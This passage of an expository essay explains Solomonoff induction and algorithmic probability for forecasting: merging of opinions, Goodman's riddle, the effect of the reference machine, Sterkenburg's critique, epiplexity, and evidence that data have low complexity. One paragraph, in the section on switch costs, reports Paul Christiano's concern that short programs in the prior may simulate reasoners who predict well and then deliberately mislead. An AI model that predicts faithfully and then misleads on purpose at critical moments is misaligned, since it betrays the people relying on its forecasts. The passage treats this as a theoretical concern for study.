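The forecaster cannot calculate this bound, because both terms involve the unknown μ and neither is computable. But she can use the definition of d(x) to get a warning that her model may be wrong. If a general-purpose compression program stores the record in 9,000 bits and her model's probabilities imply a code of 10,000 bits, the deficiency of the record under her model is at least 1,000 bits, minus the length of the decompressor. Either the record is a very improbable outcome or her model is not the source, and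 the second explanation is much more likely.

### When forecasts of the distant future agree

All the bounds so far limit the total error in forecasts of the next symbol. A forecaster may also want to know whether a drought will last ten years, or whether a pattern will hold forever. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) distinguishes one-step-ahead from infinite-horizon forecasting, and places David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's classic 1962 theorem in the infinite-horizon group.

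Blackwell and Dubins considered two people who start with different probabilities, P and Q, and watch the same data. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states their theorem that, in this case, the two people's forecasts for the entire future come together with Q-probability 1. This means that their largest disagreement about any event, however distant, tends to zero.

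Dominance satisfies the condition because P gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its probability under μ. The same bound holds for events, so any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under μ. The universal predictor's forecasts therefore merge with the true probabilities of any computable source. Two forecasters with different reference machines will also come to agree if the source is computable and they observe it for long enough. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

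Laplace's rule illustrates what goes wrong without absolute continuity. On a source that emits only ones, its next-step predictions are excellent, with a total squared error of only about 1.3. But no matter how many ones have already appeared, the rule gives probability zero to the ones continuing forever, which is certain under the source.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary. Suppose it fails. Then there is a series of events whose probability under P shrinks to zero while their probability under Q stays above some fixed level. If the forecasts merged, then after enough observations P and Q would nearly agree about all these events on most of the records that Q could produce. There are only finitely many records of a given length, and each has some positive probability under P. So P would have given the events a probability above some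 fixed level from the start, which contradicts the assumption that their probability under P shrinks to zero. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996) studies a weaker kind of merging, restricted to events in the near future, that does not require absolute continuity.

### Random sequences on which the predictor fails

Solomonoff's theorem implies that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The theorem allows exceptions if their total probability is zero. Ideally, these would all be atypical sequences, such as endless heads from a fair coin.

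Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness for single sequences makes this hope precise. In the form that Hutter and Muchnik use, a sequence is random for μ if its deficiency d(x) stays below some fixed number, however much of the sequence one reads. Such a sequence passes every effective statistical test, including the law of large numbers, and μ produces one with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik showed that, for some universal priors, M fails to converge on at least one of these sequences. Hutter had earlier found a gap in the published argument that M converges on all of them.

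The counterexample uses a fair coin and one particular random sequence, roughly the first in alphabetical order. It also uses a function r, constructed so that for any universal prior, either the prior or an equal mixture of the prior and r fails to converge on this sequence. The mixture is also a universal prior, so at least one universal prior fails. That prior's forecasts differ from 50% by more than a fixed amount at a share of the steps that does not shrink to zero.

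This doesn't matter in practice, because a fair coin has zero probability of producing that sequence and all the error bounds still hold. But it does mean that the predictor is not guaranteed to succeed on every sequence that looks typical of its source. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether a better choice of universal prior would converge on all random sequences. They did find a predictor that does, but it doesn't dominate all the semimeasures that M covers.

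### Convergence without a given source

Müller takes P to be the actual chances, so there is no separate source for P to converge to. He instead uses convergence to explain why observers would still find themselves in a world with simple statistical laws. In one of his examples, a physicist measures the spin of a single particle alternately in two perpendicular directions. The law is very short, but the results are as random as coin tosses. A test that must keep returning "yes" does not capture such a law well.

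His theorem on asymptotic computability states that, for every computable μ, the probability under P that

P(b | x) − μ(b | x) → 0 for both values of b, as the record x grows,

is at least 2^(−K(μ)). By Solomonoff's theorem, there is a set of infinite records on which the forecasts converge to those of μ, and this set has probability 1 under μ. By dominance, P gives the same set at least 2^(−K(μ)) times that probability.

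Müller uses the set of probability 1 because random input does not guarantee convergence on every resulting output. For the same reason, a more direct argument that he notes is tempting fails: with probability 2^(−K(μ)), the coin flips on the input tape begin with the shortest interpreter for μ, and the flips that follow are random, so the output should be typical of μ and the forecasts should converge.

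For a law with a 20-bit description, the theorem gives a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million, that the forecasts settle on those of the law. For a 200-bit law, the minimum is 2^(−200), or about 6 in 10^61. Müller infers that observers should expect simple laws. He does not know whether the forecasts converge to some computable source with total probability 1. If a forecaster treats P as her degree of belief, the theorem sets a minimum for the probability she assigned, before seeing any data, to her forecasts settling on those of μ. It is not evidence that μ is the source of her data.

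## Choosing a description language and weighing rival patterns

Suppose the rainfall forecast has come within 5 mm every day so far, so the forecaster's record contains only ones. The record passes a simple test of this pattern if its latest symbol is a 1. A rival test is the same up to day N, but after day N the record passes it only if the latest symbol is a 0. If day N is still in the future, the record has passed both tests every day. Both tests are computable and sustainable, so the persistence theorem covers both, yet they give opposite results on every day after N.

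Müller uses such a pair of tests to restate what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman invented the color "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from observation alone which color to expect after the date. Müller answers that the persistence theorem describes only the long run, and that the simpler pattern becomes stable much sooner. The rival would become stable only if the record ran well past N and the symbols had switched.

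### The cost of a switch

A program that prints N ones and then zeros needs a description of N and an instruction to switch, which a program for endless ones does not. The rival pattern therefore needs about K(N) more bits, and its odds against the unbroken pattern are about 2^(−K(N)). Data from before the switch do not change these odds, because both patterns predict them correctly.

For most numbers with 30 binary digits, the odds on the rival are therefore at most about one in a billion. If N is 2^30 and its description takes 10 bits, the odds are about one in a thousand.

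The forecaster usually wants to know whether the pattern will switch at any later time, so we have to add up the probabilities of all later values of N. A description of N must also mark its own end, so that the machine can tell where the rest of the program begins. Suppose it takes 8 bits to specify that N has 30 binary digits. An ordinary number of that length then takes 38 bits to describe, which gives it a probability of one in 275 billion. There are about 537 million such numbers, and their probabilities add up to about one in 500. A run of 537 million ones therefore has roughly a 0.2% chance of breaking before it doubles in length, compared with about 50% under Laplace's rule.

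Let T(n) be the sum of 2^(−K(N)) over all N from n upwards. T(n) tends to zero because the sum over all numbers is at most 1, but it shrinks more slowly than any computable rate. For example, T(n) does not always stay below 1/log2(log2 n), even though that bound itself shrinks extremely slowly. The bound reaches 2^(−1000) at n = 2^(2^(2^1000)). That formula is short, so the number might have a 40-bit description, and a switch at exactly that time would have odds of 2^(−40). T(n) includes this term, so it exceeds the bound there.

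The same argument rules out every computable bound that shrinks to zero. A short program can search for the first n at which the bound falls below 2^(−k). Describing this n takes little more than describing k, which needs at most about 2 log2 k bits. A switch at that n therefore has odds of at least about 1/k^2, which for large k is far more than 2^(−k). So no formula can give the length of run the forecaster needs for a given degree of confidence that the pattern will never switch.

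Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that some short programs may simulate worlds containing reasoners, who could predict the data well for a long time and then make wrong predictions on purpose. One reply is that such a program loses most of its probability when it makes a confident wrong prediction, so for a computable source the bound of K(μ) ln 2 on total expected squared error covers the errors these programs cause. However, a few errors at critical moments could still do harm.

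### A language in which the rival is simpler

The penalty of K(N) bits depends on the reference machine. A machine V could run every program as an ordinary machine U does, but flip each output symbol after position N. The short program that prints endless ones on U would then print N ones followed by zeros on V. The rival is therefore the simple pattern on V, and a program that prints an unbroken run of ones must include a description of N.

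V is as universal as U. Müller proves that recoding a universal machine's output leaves it universal if the recoding is computable, another program can undo it, and it keeps prefixes as prefixes. He also proves that such a recoding doesn't change the set of algorithmic probabilities, one for each universal machine, so the set as a whole favors neither pattern.

Still, no machine can make most of the rivals as probable as the unbroken pattern, because the rivals' probabilities add up to at most 1. If a machine gives endless ones a probability of 2^(−20), then however strange its language, at most about a million switch times can be as probable as no switch, and the infinitely many others must be less probable.

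The invariance theorem limits how far two machines can disagree. For any two universal machines U and V of the type used here, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof starts with the shortest program for x on V. Putting an interpreter for V, written in the language of U, in front of that program gives a program that prints x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction.

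*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to the programming languages LISP and Python, and warns that the constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings. The notes add that a machine must do more than simulate every other machine for the theorem to hold. A machine that reads each program as a row of ones, identified by the number of ones, can simulate all the others, but its programs are vastly longer.

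For prediction, changing the machine changes the error bound by a constant. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a source with a 200-bit description on one machine may need 1,200 bits on the other. The bound on total expected squared error then rises from 139 to 832. For daily rain forecasts, this means the expected squared error could exceed 0.01 every day for up to 38 years under the first bound and 228 years under the second. The second bound is no use to a forecaster with ten years of data.

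*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) distinguishes two ways of reading the theorem. If we fix two machines and let the record grow, the difference in description length per symbol goes to zero. With a constant of 1,000 bits and a million symbols, it is at most 0.001 bits per symbol. But if we fix the record and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. A forecaster comparing rival patterns has a fixed record, so the theorem gives her no ranking until she chooses a machine.

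### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter examined how badly the choice of description language can turn out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They prove that mixing a universal prior with any other prior that a program can approximate from below gives another universal prior. Suppose we give 99.9% of the weight to the source that emits N ones and then only zeros, and 0.1% to M. After N ones, the mixture assigns at least 99.9% probability to the next symbol being 0. Every string still has at least a thousandth of its probability under M, so dominance holds with a loss of only about 10 bits.

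If the next symbol is a 1 after all, the favored source is ruled out and the mixture predicts exactly as M does from then on. Its total log loss can exceed M's by at most 10 bits. If M had a smaller share, the mixture could make many more such mistakes. Ebtekar and colleagues state the general result that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any given finite length.

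A forecaster who keeps observing will eventually correct a bad prior, but someone whose forecasts determine what she observes may not. A lender who refuses every applicant from one district never learns whether they would have repaid. Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. Their "dogmatic prior" gives a high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy leads to the worst outcome forever. As long as AIXI expects a reward above some small amount ε from following the policy, it never departs from it and so never sees evidence against the hypothesis.

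Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and an ordinary one can fail to exclude such machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives upper bounds on the lengths of these interpreters. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about log2(1/ε) bits, or 10 bits if ε is 0.001. In the other direction, the interpreter needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it can be short if the policy is simple. The requirement also depends on first choosing an ordinary machine, which leaves the original choice open. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it cannot allow arbitrary weights on the rival hypotheses.

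### Keeping only what every machine predicts

Müller accepts that no machine is the correct one. He also reports that averaging over all machines to get a single set of probabilities is impossible in principle. In his theory, a statement counts as a prediction only if it is true for every universal machine. One may use any machine but must keep the same one as new data arrive. *Realism about the external world* (2026) restates the rule and compares it with normal practice in algorithmic information theory, where theorems hold for every universal machine and probabilities are defined only up to a constant factor.

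Some useful statements hold on every universal machine. The probability of another 1 after n ones tends to 1 as n grows, the persistence theorem holds, and forecasts for computable sources converge. But the probability that the forecaster's run of ones breaks tomorrow can be almost any number between 0 and 1, depending on the machine.

Müller discusses this objection in an imagined conversation between two physicists. One asks for the actual probability that a regularity will continue after n observations. The other replies that nature may not contain enough structure to fix such a number, just as quantum theory does not fix the result of a single measurement. That position is coherent for a theory of physics, but a forecaster deciding whether to rely on a model next week needs a number, or at least a ranking, and the statements that hold for all machines do not provide one. Even Müller's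 preference for the simpler of Goodman's patterns does not hold for all machines at a given N, since V reverses it.

### Measuring simplicity from an information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code with short descriptions for its most probable strings, so any preference can count as a preference for simplicity. They propose instead to measure how accessible a pattern is given all the information available to the forecaster, which they call her information vantage point. For example, a description of *Hamlet* has to contain the whole text, perhaps compressed, if she doesn't have the play, but a short command that downloads it is enough if she has an internet connection.

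This matters for Goodman's riddle. Suppose the forecaster's model relies on a satellite that its operator will switch off on day 4,217. Specifying that number takes 13 binary digits, plus 7 bits to give the number of digits, so a switch on that day has odds of about one in a million. If she has the operator's schedule, a program can refer to "the day the satellite goes off", and if that reference takes 8 bits, the odds rise to one in 256. A calendar that lists every day would not help, because finding day 4,217 in it takes as many bits as writing the number down. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, where directions to a particular book are as long as its text.

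Formally, they give the reference machine a second input tape. The first holds the program and the second holds q, a string containing all the forecaster's information. M^q(x) is the algorithmic probability of x when every program can consult q. The log loss of a predictor ν on the record x is L(ν, x) = log2(1/ν(x)), the total number of bits it pays for predicting x. A rival predictor μ_p runs a program p, with random bits on the second tape. The information that p contains about x, beyond what is in q, is

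I^q(p : x) = log2( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ),

where M^(p,q) has access to both strings. It is the number of bits that access to p would save the forecaster in predicting x. Their Theorem 3 states that, for every p, q and x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) − I^p(q : x) + constant ≤ I^q(p : x) + constant,

where the constants depend only on the reference machine.

The proof starts from the difference in loss, which is log2(μ_p(x)/M^q(x)). If p is on the second tape, there is a fixed chance that the coin flips begin with an instruction to run p and feed it the remaining flips. M^p(x) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x), and the difference in loss is at most log2(M^p(x)/M^q(x)) plus a constant. Multiplying and dividing the ratio inside the logarithm by M^(p,q)(x) turns it into I^q(p : x) − I^p(q : x). Because a program can always ignore q, I^p(q : x) cannot fall below zero by more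 than a constant, so dropping it gives the simpler bound.

If the forecaster's ideal predictor needs 6,000 bits to encode a record and a rival needs 5,700, the rival's program must contain about 300 bits of information about that record that the forecaster did not have. The rival's advantage depends on this information, not on the length of its program. A program that includes an endless list of random digits is infinitely long, but digits unrelated to the data give it no advantage.

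A short program is also unlikely to create much of this information. In their Theorem 5, Ebtekar and colleagues consider a program of r bits that uses q and random bits to generate rival predictors. The expected extra information in its output is at most r bits plus a constant. Their proof also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 2^(−k). For a 100-bit program, the limit is 100 bits plus the constant, and the chance of exceeding it by 10 bits is less than one in a thousand.

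Like Solomonoff's bound, Theorem 3 limits only the total loss, and no one can run M^q. The theorem also does not guarantee accurate forecasts. If the record switches on a day that nothing in q singles out, the ideal predictor will be wrong about the switch. A rival with that day built in will do better, but the forecaster could not have picked it out from all the others beforehand.

The choice of machine still has some effect, because the constants depend on it. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that U matters little, since a forecaster with a more suitable computer can include a description of it in q, and that one can choose U so that the constants are small. But the theorem holds for every universal machine of their type, including one with an arbitrary switch time built in. To reject that machine, we have to judge that the switch time is not part of what we know. This judgment is easier to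 defend than a claim that one programming language is simpler than all others, but it doesn't follow from any theorem.

### Sterkenburg's case against a universal prior

Sterkenburg doubts that the theory has identified a universal predictor. He starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set in 1963. A universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

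No predictor meets both conditions. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because a program generates it. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, or at least 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps, while a rival with the sequence built in loses nothing.

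Solomonoff and Levin avoided this problem by enlarging the class of predictors to include all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. M belongs to this class. But the forecasts come from the ratio M(xa)/M(x), and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate these ratios from below. If one could, it could build a sequence by writing a run of ones, waiting until its estimate for another 1 passed one half, adding a 0, and repeating this forever. The sequence would be computable, yet the forecasts would keep failing on it. Programs can approximate the ratios only in a weaker sense, in which later estimates may be worse than earlier ones. If the class is enlarged again to include all predictors that can be approximated in this weaker sense, Putnam's argument applies to the new class too.

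One could drop the requirement that the predictor be computable. Sterkenburg replies that a plain weighted average of all computable sources would then do just as well. It would also rest on the more natural assumption that the source is computable. That is still an assumption about the world, and a prior that depends on it is not universal.

He is also skeptical that the theory supports Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The proofs of convergence use dominance, which requires only that every candidate source get some positive probability. The same class of universal priors can be defined using random inputs other than fair coin flips, under which a shorter program need not be more probable. In Goodman's case, dominance ensures that both patterns start with a positive probability, but not that the unbroken one starts with a higher probability.

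The advice to approximate the ideal predictor does not fill this gap because, as Sterkenburg notes, any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, and Sven Neth has developed this problem into a dilemma for the theory's defenders. Sterkenburg recommends asking instead what inductive bias a method has and which kinds of data that bias suits.

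Ebtekar and colleagues accept the mathematics behind these objections. They cite Putnam's argument and repeat Sterkenburg's question of what complexity is relative to. They claim only that a rival needs extra information to do much better than M^q, not that M^q succeeds wherever success is possible. This claim answers the objection that no prior is right for every source, but not the objection about computability, because Theorem 3 gives no guarantee for the approximations that people can run.

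For a forecaster comparing rival patterns, the two positions lead to similar work. She cannot calculate K(N), but she can list the dates and thresholds that stand out in her own information, such as the end of a satellite's life or a planned change to the model. Switches at these points take few bits to describe and deserve far more attention than switches on ordinary days. For almost any trained model, one such rival is that the model is accurate until an input exceeds the largest value in the training data. This rival has a short description because the training data already contain the threshold. The moisture flowing towards Dubai in April 2024 had exceeded that threshold for the region.

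## Checking that the source is computable and simple enough

The bound of K(μ) ln 2 on total squared error is useful only if a fairly short program can compute the source's probabilities. This condition applies to the law that generates the data, so the data themselves can still be very hard to compress.

For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, each toss carries an average of 0.9 log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 log2(1/0.1), or 0.469, bits of information, so storing a million tosses takes about 469,000 bits. Describing the law, "heads with probability 9/10, whatever came before", takes perhaps 40 bits. The total expected squared error over an endless series of tosses is therefore at most 40 ln 2, or about 28.

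The repeated picture that Chernov and colleagues describe is the opposite case, because its 6.3 million bits are part of the law. The predictor's total error is on the scale of the bound. During the first copy, it can do no better than forecast 50% for each bit. The true probability is always 0 or 1, so its squared error is 0.5 per bit, or about 3.1 million in total. From the second copy onwards, it makes almost no errors.

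A forecaster can learn the odds of a noisy source quickly, but the noise never goes away. A complex law causes many errors at first, which stop once she has learned it.

### Sources with no program

Assuming that every source has a program roughly means assuming that nature is computable, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that, as far as he knew, the computability restrictions on statisticians do not apply to nature.

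A weaker version of the bound doesn't need the assumption. Let ν be a computable stand-in for the source μ. Dominance applies to ν, so over the first n symbols

D_n ≤ K(ν) + E_n,

where D_n is the KL divergence between μ and the universal predictor, and E_n is the KL divergence between μ and ν. The first term is the cost of describing the stand-in, and the second is the cost of its inaccuracy. We can choose a different stand-in for each n, so the question is how fast the smallest possible total grows.

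For many incomputable sources, the total error grows slowly. Solomonoff notes that statistical models usually have parameters with infinitely many bits, and that his analysis then needs some modification. Suppose the coin's bias is a number near 0.9 whose digits no program can print. For a million tosses, we can round the bias to ten binary places. The rounding error is at most 1/2048, which adds about 2 bits to the total. For a hundred million tosses, we need three or four more places. Over n tosses, the total grows like half of log2 n, so the average error per toss goes to zero.

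Some sequences that no program can print can also be predicted with few errors. Let the nth symbol be 1 if the nth program in a fixed list eventually halts, and 0 otherwise. If a machine is given the number of the first million programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits, it can run them all in parallel until that many have halted and then print the first million symbols. The description of a program that prints the first n symbols this way grows only in proportion to log n.

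The worst case is a source that always emits one particular patternless sequence. Any accurate stand-in then needs about one bit per symbol, and the predictor does no better than guessing. Dominance still limits its regret against any computable rival, meaning its total loss minus the rival's on the same data. But low regret doesn't imply accurate predictions here, because every computable rival does badly too.

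### Sources that keep adding facts

In practice, a law whose description keeps growing is a more common problem than one that no program can compute. For example, a shop might forecast each day whether each of its products will sell. If it takes 10 bits to state a new product's daily chance of selling accurately enough, and nothing in the earlier data helps to predict it, each new product adds 10 ln 2, or about 6.9, to the bound on total squared error.

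If products stay on the shelves for 700 days, the bound averages 0.01 per forecast, which corresponds to an error of about 7 percentage points in the stated chance. If they stay for 30 days, the average is 0.23, or about 34 percentage points. If they stay for one day, the bound is 6.9 per forecast, which is useless because the squared error cannot exceed 2. In general, r new bits per forecast give a bound of r ln 2 on the average squared error. This bound stays below 0.01 only if there is no more than about one new bit every 69 forecasts.

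We could instead treat the new facts as noise. If the shop in effect draws each product's popularity at random from a fixed distribution, a program for the source only has to specify that distribution, so K(μ) and the bound are small. But the "true" probability that a new product will sell is now an average over all the popularities it might have. The bound then guarantees only that the predictor's forecasts come close to those of someone who knows the distribution but nothing about the particular product. Forecasts can therefore be poor even when the bound is small, and the forecaster has to check which facts her choice of μ includes.

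Ebtekar and colleagues give examples of facts that no earlier learner could have derived. A learner in 1960 could not have predicted later trends in the arts, culture and politics, or the readings of telescopes not yet built.

### Short laws that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. A test is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed length. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

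Suppose a generator with a 2,000-bit program turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The universal predictor has unlimited computing time, so its total log loss is at most about 2,256 bits, and it soon predicts nearly every symbol correctly. A practical predictor loses about one bit per symbol, or a million bits. Trying every seed at a billion billion per second would take about 4 × 10^51 years. K(μ) is small and the bound is correct, but no predictor that anyone can run can approach it.

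Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes computing time into account. They consider programs that define a probability distribution over strings of length n and can both draw samples from it and calculate the probability of any string within T(n) steps. For a random dataset X, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

which is the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to that observer. For a million tosses of the 90% coin, the epiplexity is a few dozen bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 469,000.

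For a pseudorandom string of n bits and polynomial-time observers, they prove that

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage of the best test. The string therefore looks like pure noise with almost no structure. If a fast program could encode such strings in noticeably fewer than n bits, its code lengths would distinguish them from coin flips, which the definition of a generator rules out. Putting a time limit on K alone does not have this effect. The generator runs quickly, so generator plus seed is still a short and fast description. In the definition of epiplexity, the average runs over all seeds, so the program cannot have the right one built in.

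An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how hard it can be to judge from a law's length whether it is learnable. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and all cells update at once by a rule that depends on each cell's own value and those of its two neighbors. Only 256 such rules exist, so 8 bits specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained language-model networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from a random start, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule. The networks quickly learned to predict the result of rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they improved slowly and kept improving with more computing power.

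Some patterns can be learned, but only with steeply increasing amounts of computation. In another test, the network received a row of 32 cells with the first h cells hidden and had to predict the result of four updates under rule 30. The computation needed to learn this grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried every possible combination of values for the hidden cells.

A network with too little computing power may also learn something other than the true law. For rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly needed increasingly long descriptions as they improved, probably because they were learning how recurring shapes in the rows move and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because it had found the rule itself. If a forecaster has a network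 of the first kind, the short description of the source doesn't guarantee how long the network's long, approximate pattern will hold.

### What compression can establish

A record's description length is at most its compressed size plus the size of the decompressor. Compression by more than a few bits is strong evidence of structure, because coin flips rarely produce a string that compresses that much.

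Failing to compress data does not prove that it has no short description. Solomonoff remarks that however long we search, we can't be sure that ten more minutes wouldn't reveal a regularity. Gregory Chaitin proved a stronger result in 1974. For any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that the system contains no proof that any particular string has a complexity above L, even though nearly all long strings do. If there were such proofs for every L, a program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the string it was about. That program needs little more than the rules of the system and the number L. If L is large enough, the program is shorter than L bits, so the string's complexity is below L, which contradicts the proof. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

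Compressed size includes both the law and the noise, so the coin's 469,000 bits don't show whether the law takes 40 bits or 400,000. Finzi and colleagues estimate the law's share from a training curve. At each step, they measure the network's loss on data it has not yet seen and subtract the finished network's loss on the same data. The sum of these differences is roughly the information the network has absorbed. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.5 bits per symbol over the first 100,000 symbols and then stays flat, the estimate is 25,000 bits. They warn that this estimate is heuristic because it is the difference between two upper bounds. They also use a more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long and gives estimates several times smaller.

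A loss curve that is still falling at the end of the record is a warning sign, because the network is still learning structure and the law may keep growing. Published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls with more parameters and data, suggest that this is common. From them, Finzi and colleagues derive that, with unlimited computing power, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where β measures how quickly loss falls with more data. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would contain about five times as much structure, or half as much per token. The law of such a source keeps growing, but the average extra loss per forecast from having to learn it keeps falling.

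All these checks examine past data. A record of a million zeros has a very short description, but almost all of its possible continuations are close to incompressible. So a forecaster needs some reason beyond the past data's compressibility to expect future data to be compressible.

### Evidence from real datasets and networks

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue on empirical grounds that real datasets have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward it, so a single kind of network can learn in many fields.

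They used the standard program bzip2 to compress two large datasets and a randomly shuffled copy of each. A set of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 MB, compared with 837 MB for its shuffled copy. LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, shrank to 8.36 GB, compared with 9.69 GB for its shuffled copy. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each symbol the same, so the difference in size is due to the order of the symbols.

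For prediction, the rule that links inputs to labels matters more than the inputs, so Goldblum and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to store the labels when the inputs are already known. A trained network can be used to encode the labels, and the length of the code is the network's total log loss plus the length of the network's description. To keep that description short, they let only 250 to 5,000 numbers vary during training and stored them at low precision. On most of the tables of data they tried, and on two standard collections of labeled images, the total was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly, which would not be possible if the labels were random.

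They then gave tables of data to networks designed for images, with each column of the table as one pixel. The subjects included advertising clicks and airline delays, where neighboring pixels have nothing to do with each other. The networks still predicted well. A standard bound limits how much worse a network can do on fresh data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on fresh data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

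where K is the description length of the trained network and n is the number of training examples. For a 5,000-bit network, 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the extra error is at most about 19 percentage points. In the experiments, this bound came close to the measured error, so the networks' simplicity was enough to explain most of their success. The bound assumes that the fresh data are independent draws from the same source.

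The evidence on language models is more mixed. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate it. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i generates 0, 3, 8, 15. Larger versions of the model had a stronger preference for short formulas. To find out whether this preference exists before training, Goldblum and colleagues drew 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 from each of several versions of GPT-2. They scored each sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random sequences averaged 98.36, those from untrained networks about 98.00, and those from trained networks between 46 and 61.

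The difference for untrained networks is statistically certain but only about a third of a symbol. By this measure, nearly all the preference comes from training on text. The score detects only repetition, so the binary digits of π would count as highly complex.

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bounds on complexity are probably loose, and that they can't be sure the pattern holds for all datasets. Published datasets are also a biased sample, because people rarely publish one unless they expect it to contain something learnable. A forecaster whose data was produced differently should run the compression checks herself.

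### Why past success cannot justify the preference

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these results. They object that the argument is itself an inference from past to future, because it uses the success of simplicity on past problems to justify trusting it on new ones. They show that the counting argument behind No Free Lunch applies to this inference too.

Suppose a learner faces N problems, each with an unknown function from n inputs to k values, and sees the entire function after each problem. Once she has seen m functions, k^((N−m)n) complete lists of functions fit her experience. Each of the k^n possible functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of those lists, so her experience gives her no reason to expect one over another. The proof numbers the possible functions and treats the whole list as a single unknown function from each problem to the number of its function, so the original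 count applies. If the answer to a thousand problems with inputs and outputs from 0 to 18 has always been "return the input", the next answer could still be any of 19^19 functions, or about 2 × 10^24.

Evolution has the same problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive a new input, and only those that return it survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, one in 19 of the creatures that survive the first three days also survives the fourth, which is no better than chance.

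A very small initial bias changes this. Suppose one creature in a million is born with the rule "return the input" and the rest have random functions. After three days, creatures with that rule make up about 0.7% of survivors, and after six days about 98%. Selection strengthened the bias but could not have created it. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that nature had such a bias, because molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones.

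They then defend the bias without relying on its past performance, using their theorem that another method needs extra information to do much better than the ideal predictor. This gives the forecaster a reason to use the predictor even if she has no evidence that the world is simple, because no method she could construct from her own information would do much better. That reason applies in full only to the ideal predictor, not to the approximations people can run.

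The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues still matters to a forecaster who already favors short programs. The persistence theorem applies to the test "bzip2 has shortened at least 90% of the datasets so far" because the test is computable and sustainable. Each further collection of similar datasets can therefore increase the forecaster's confidence.

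## Deciding which kinds of shift the guarantees cover

A simple source can still produce a record that fits more than one rule. Suppose a weather station on the coast records each day whether the wind came from the sea, whether the air was humid and whether it rained. So far, every day with a sea wind has been humid and rainy, and every other day has been neither. The wind rule, "rain when the wind comes from the sea", and the humidity rule, "rain when the air is humid", both fit the whole record.

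Suppose the wind rule has a prior weight of 2^(−10), the humidity rule has 2^(−13), and no other rule fits the record. The wind rule is then eight times as probable as the humidity rule, so the predictor gives it a probability of 8/9. The forecaster then moves the model to an inland valley, where humid air arrives with a land wind on 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. It rains on those days, so the humidity rule is right. On all other days the two rules still agree and are right.

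Whether the guarantees apply depends on what has changed and on whether the predictor is still learning.

| Kind of shift | Do the guarantees apply? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that follows a computable rule within one record | Yes, but the bound includes the bits that describe the change | The source's program also states when wind and humidity part |
| Covariate shift, with the outcome known after each forecast | Yes, for the outcomes | At most one error |
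| A changed rule linking inputs to outcomes | Only if a program describes both rules and the time of the change | Both rules fail |
| Any shift, with a frozen predictor | No | About 16 errors a year |
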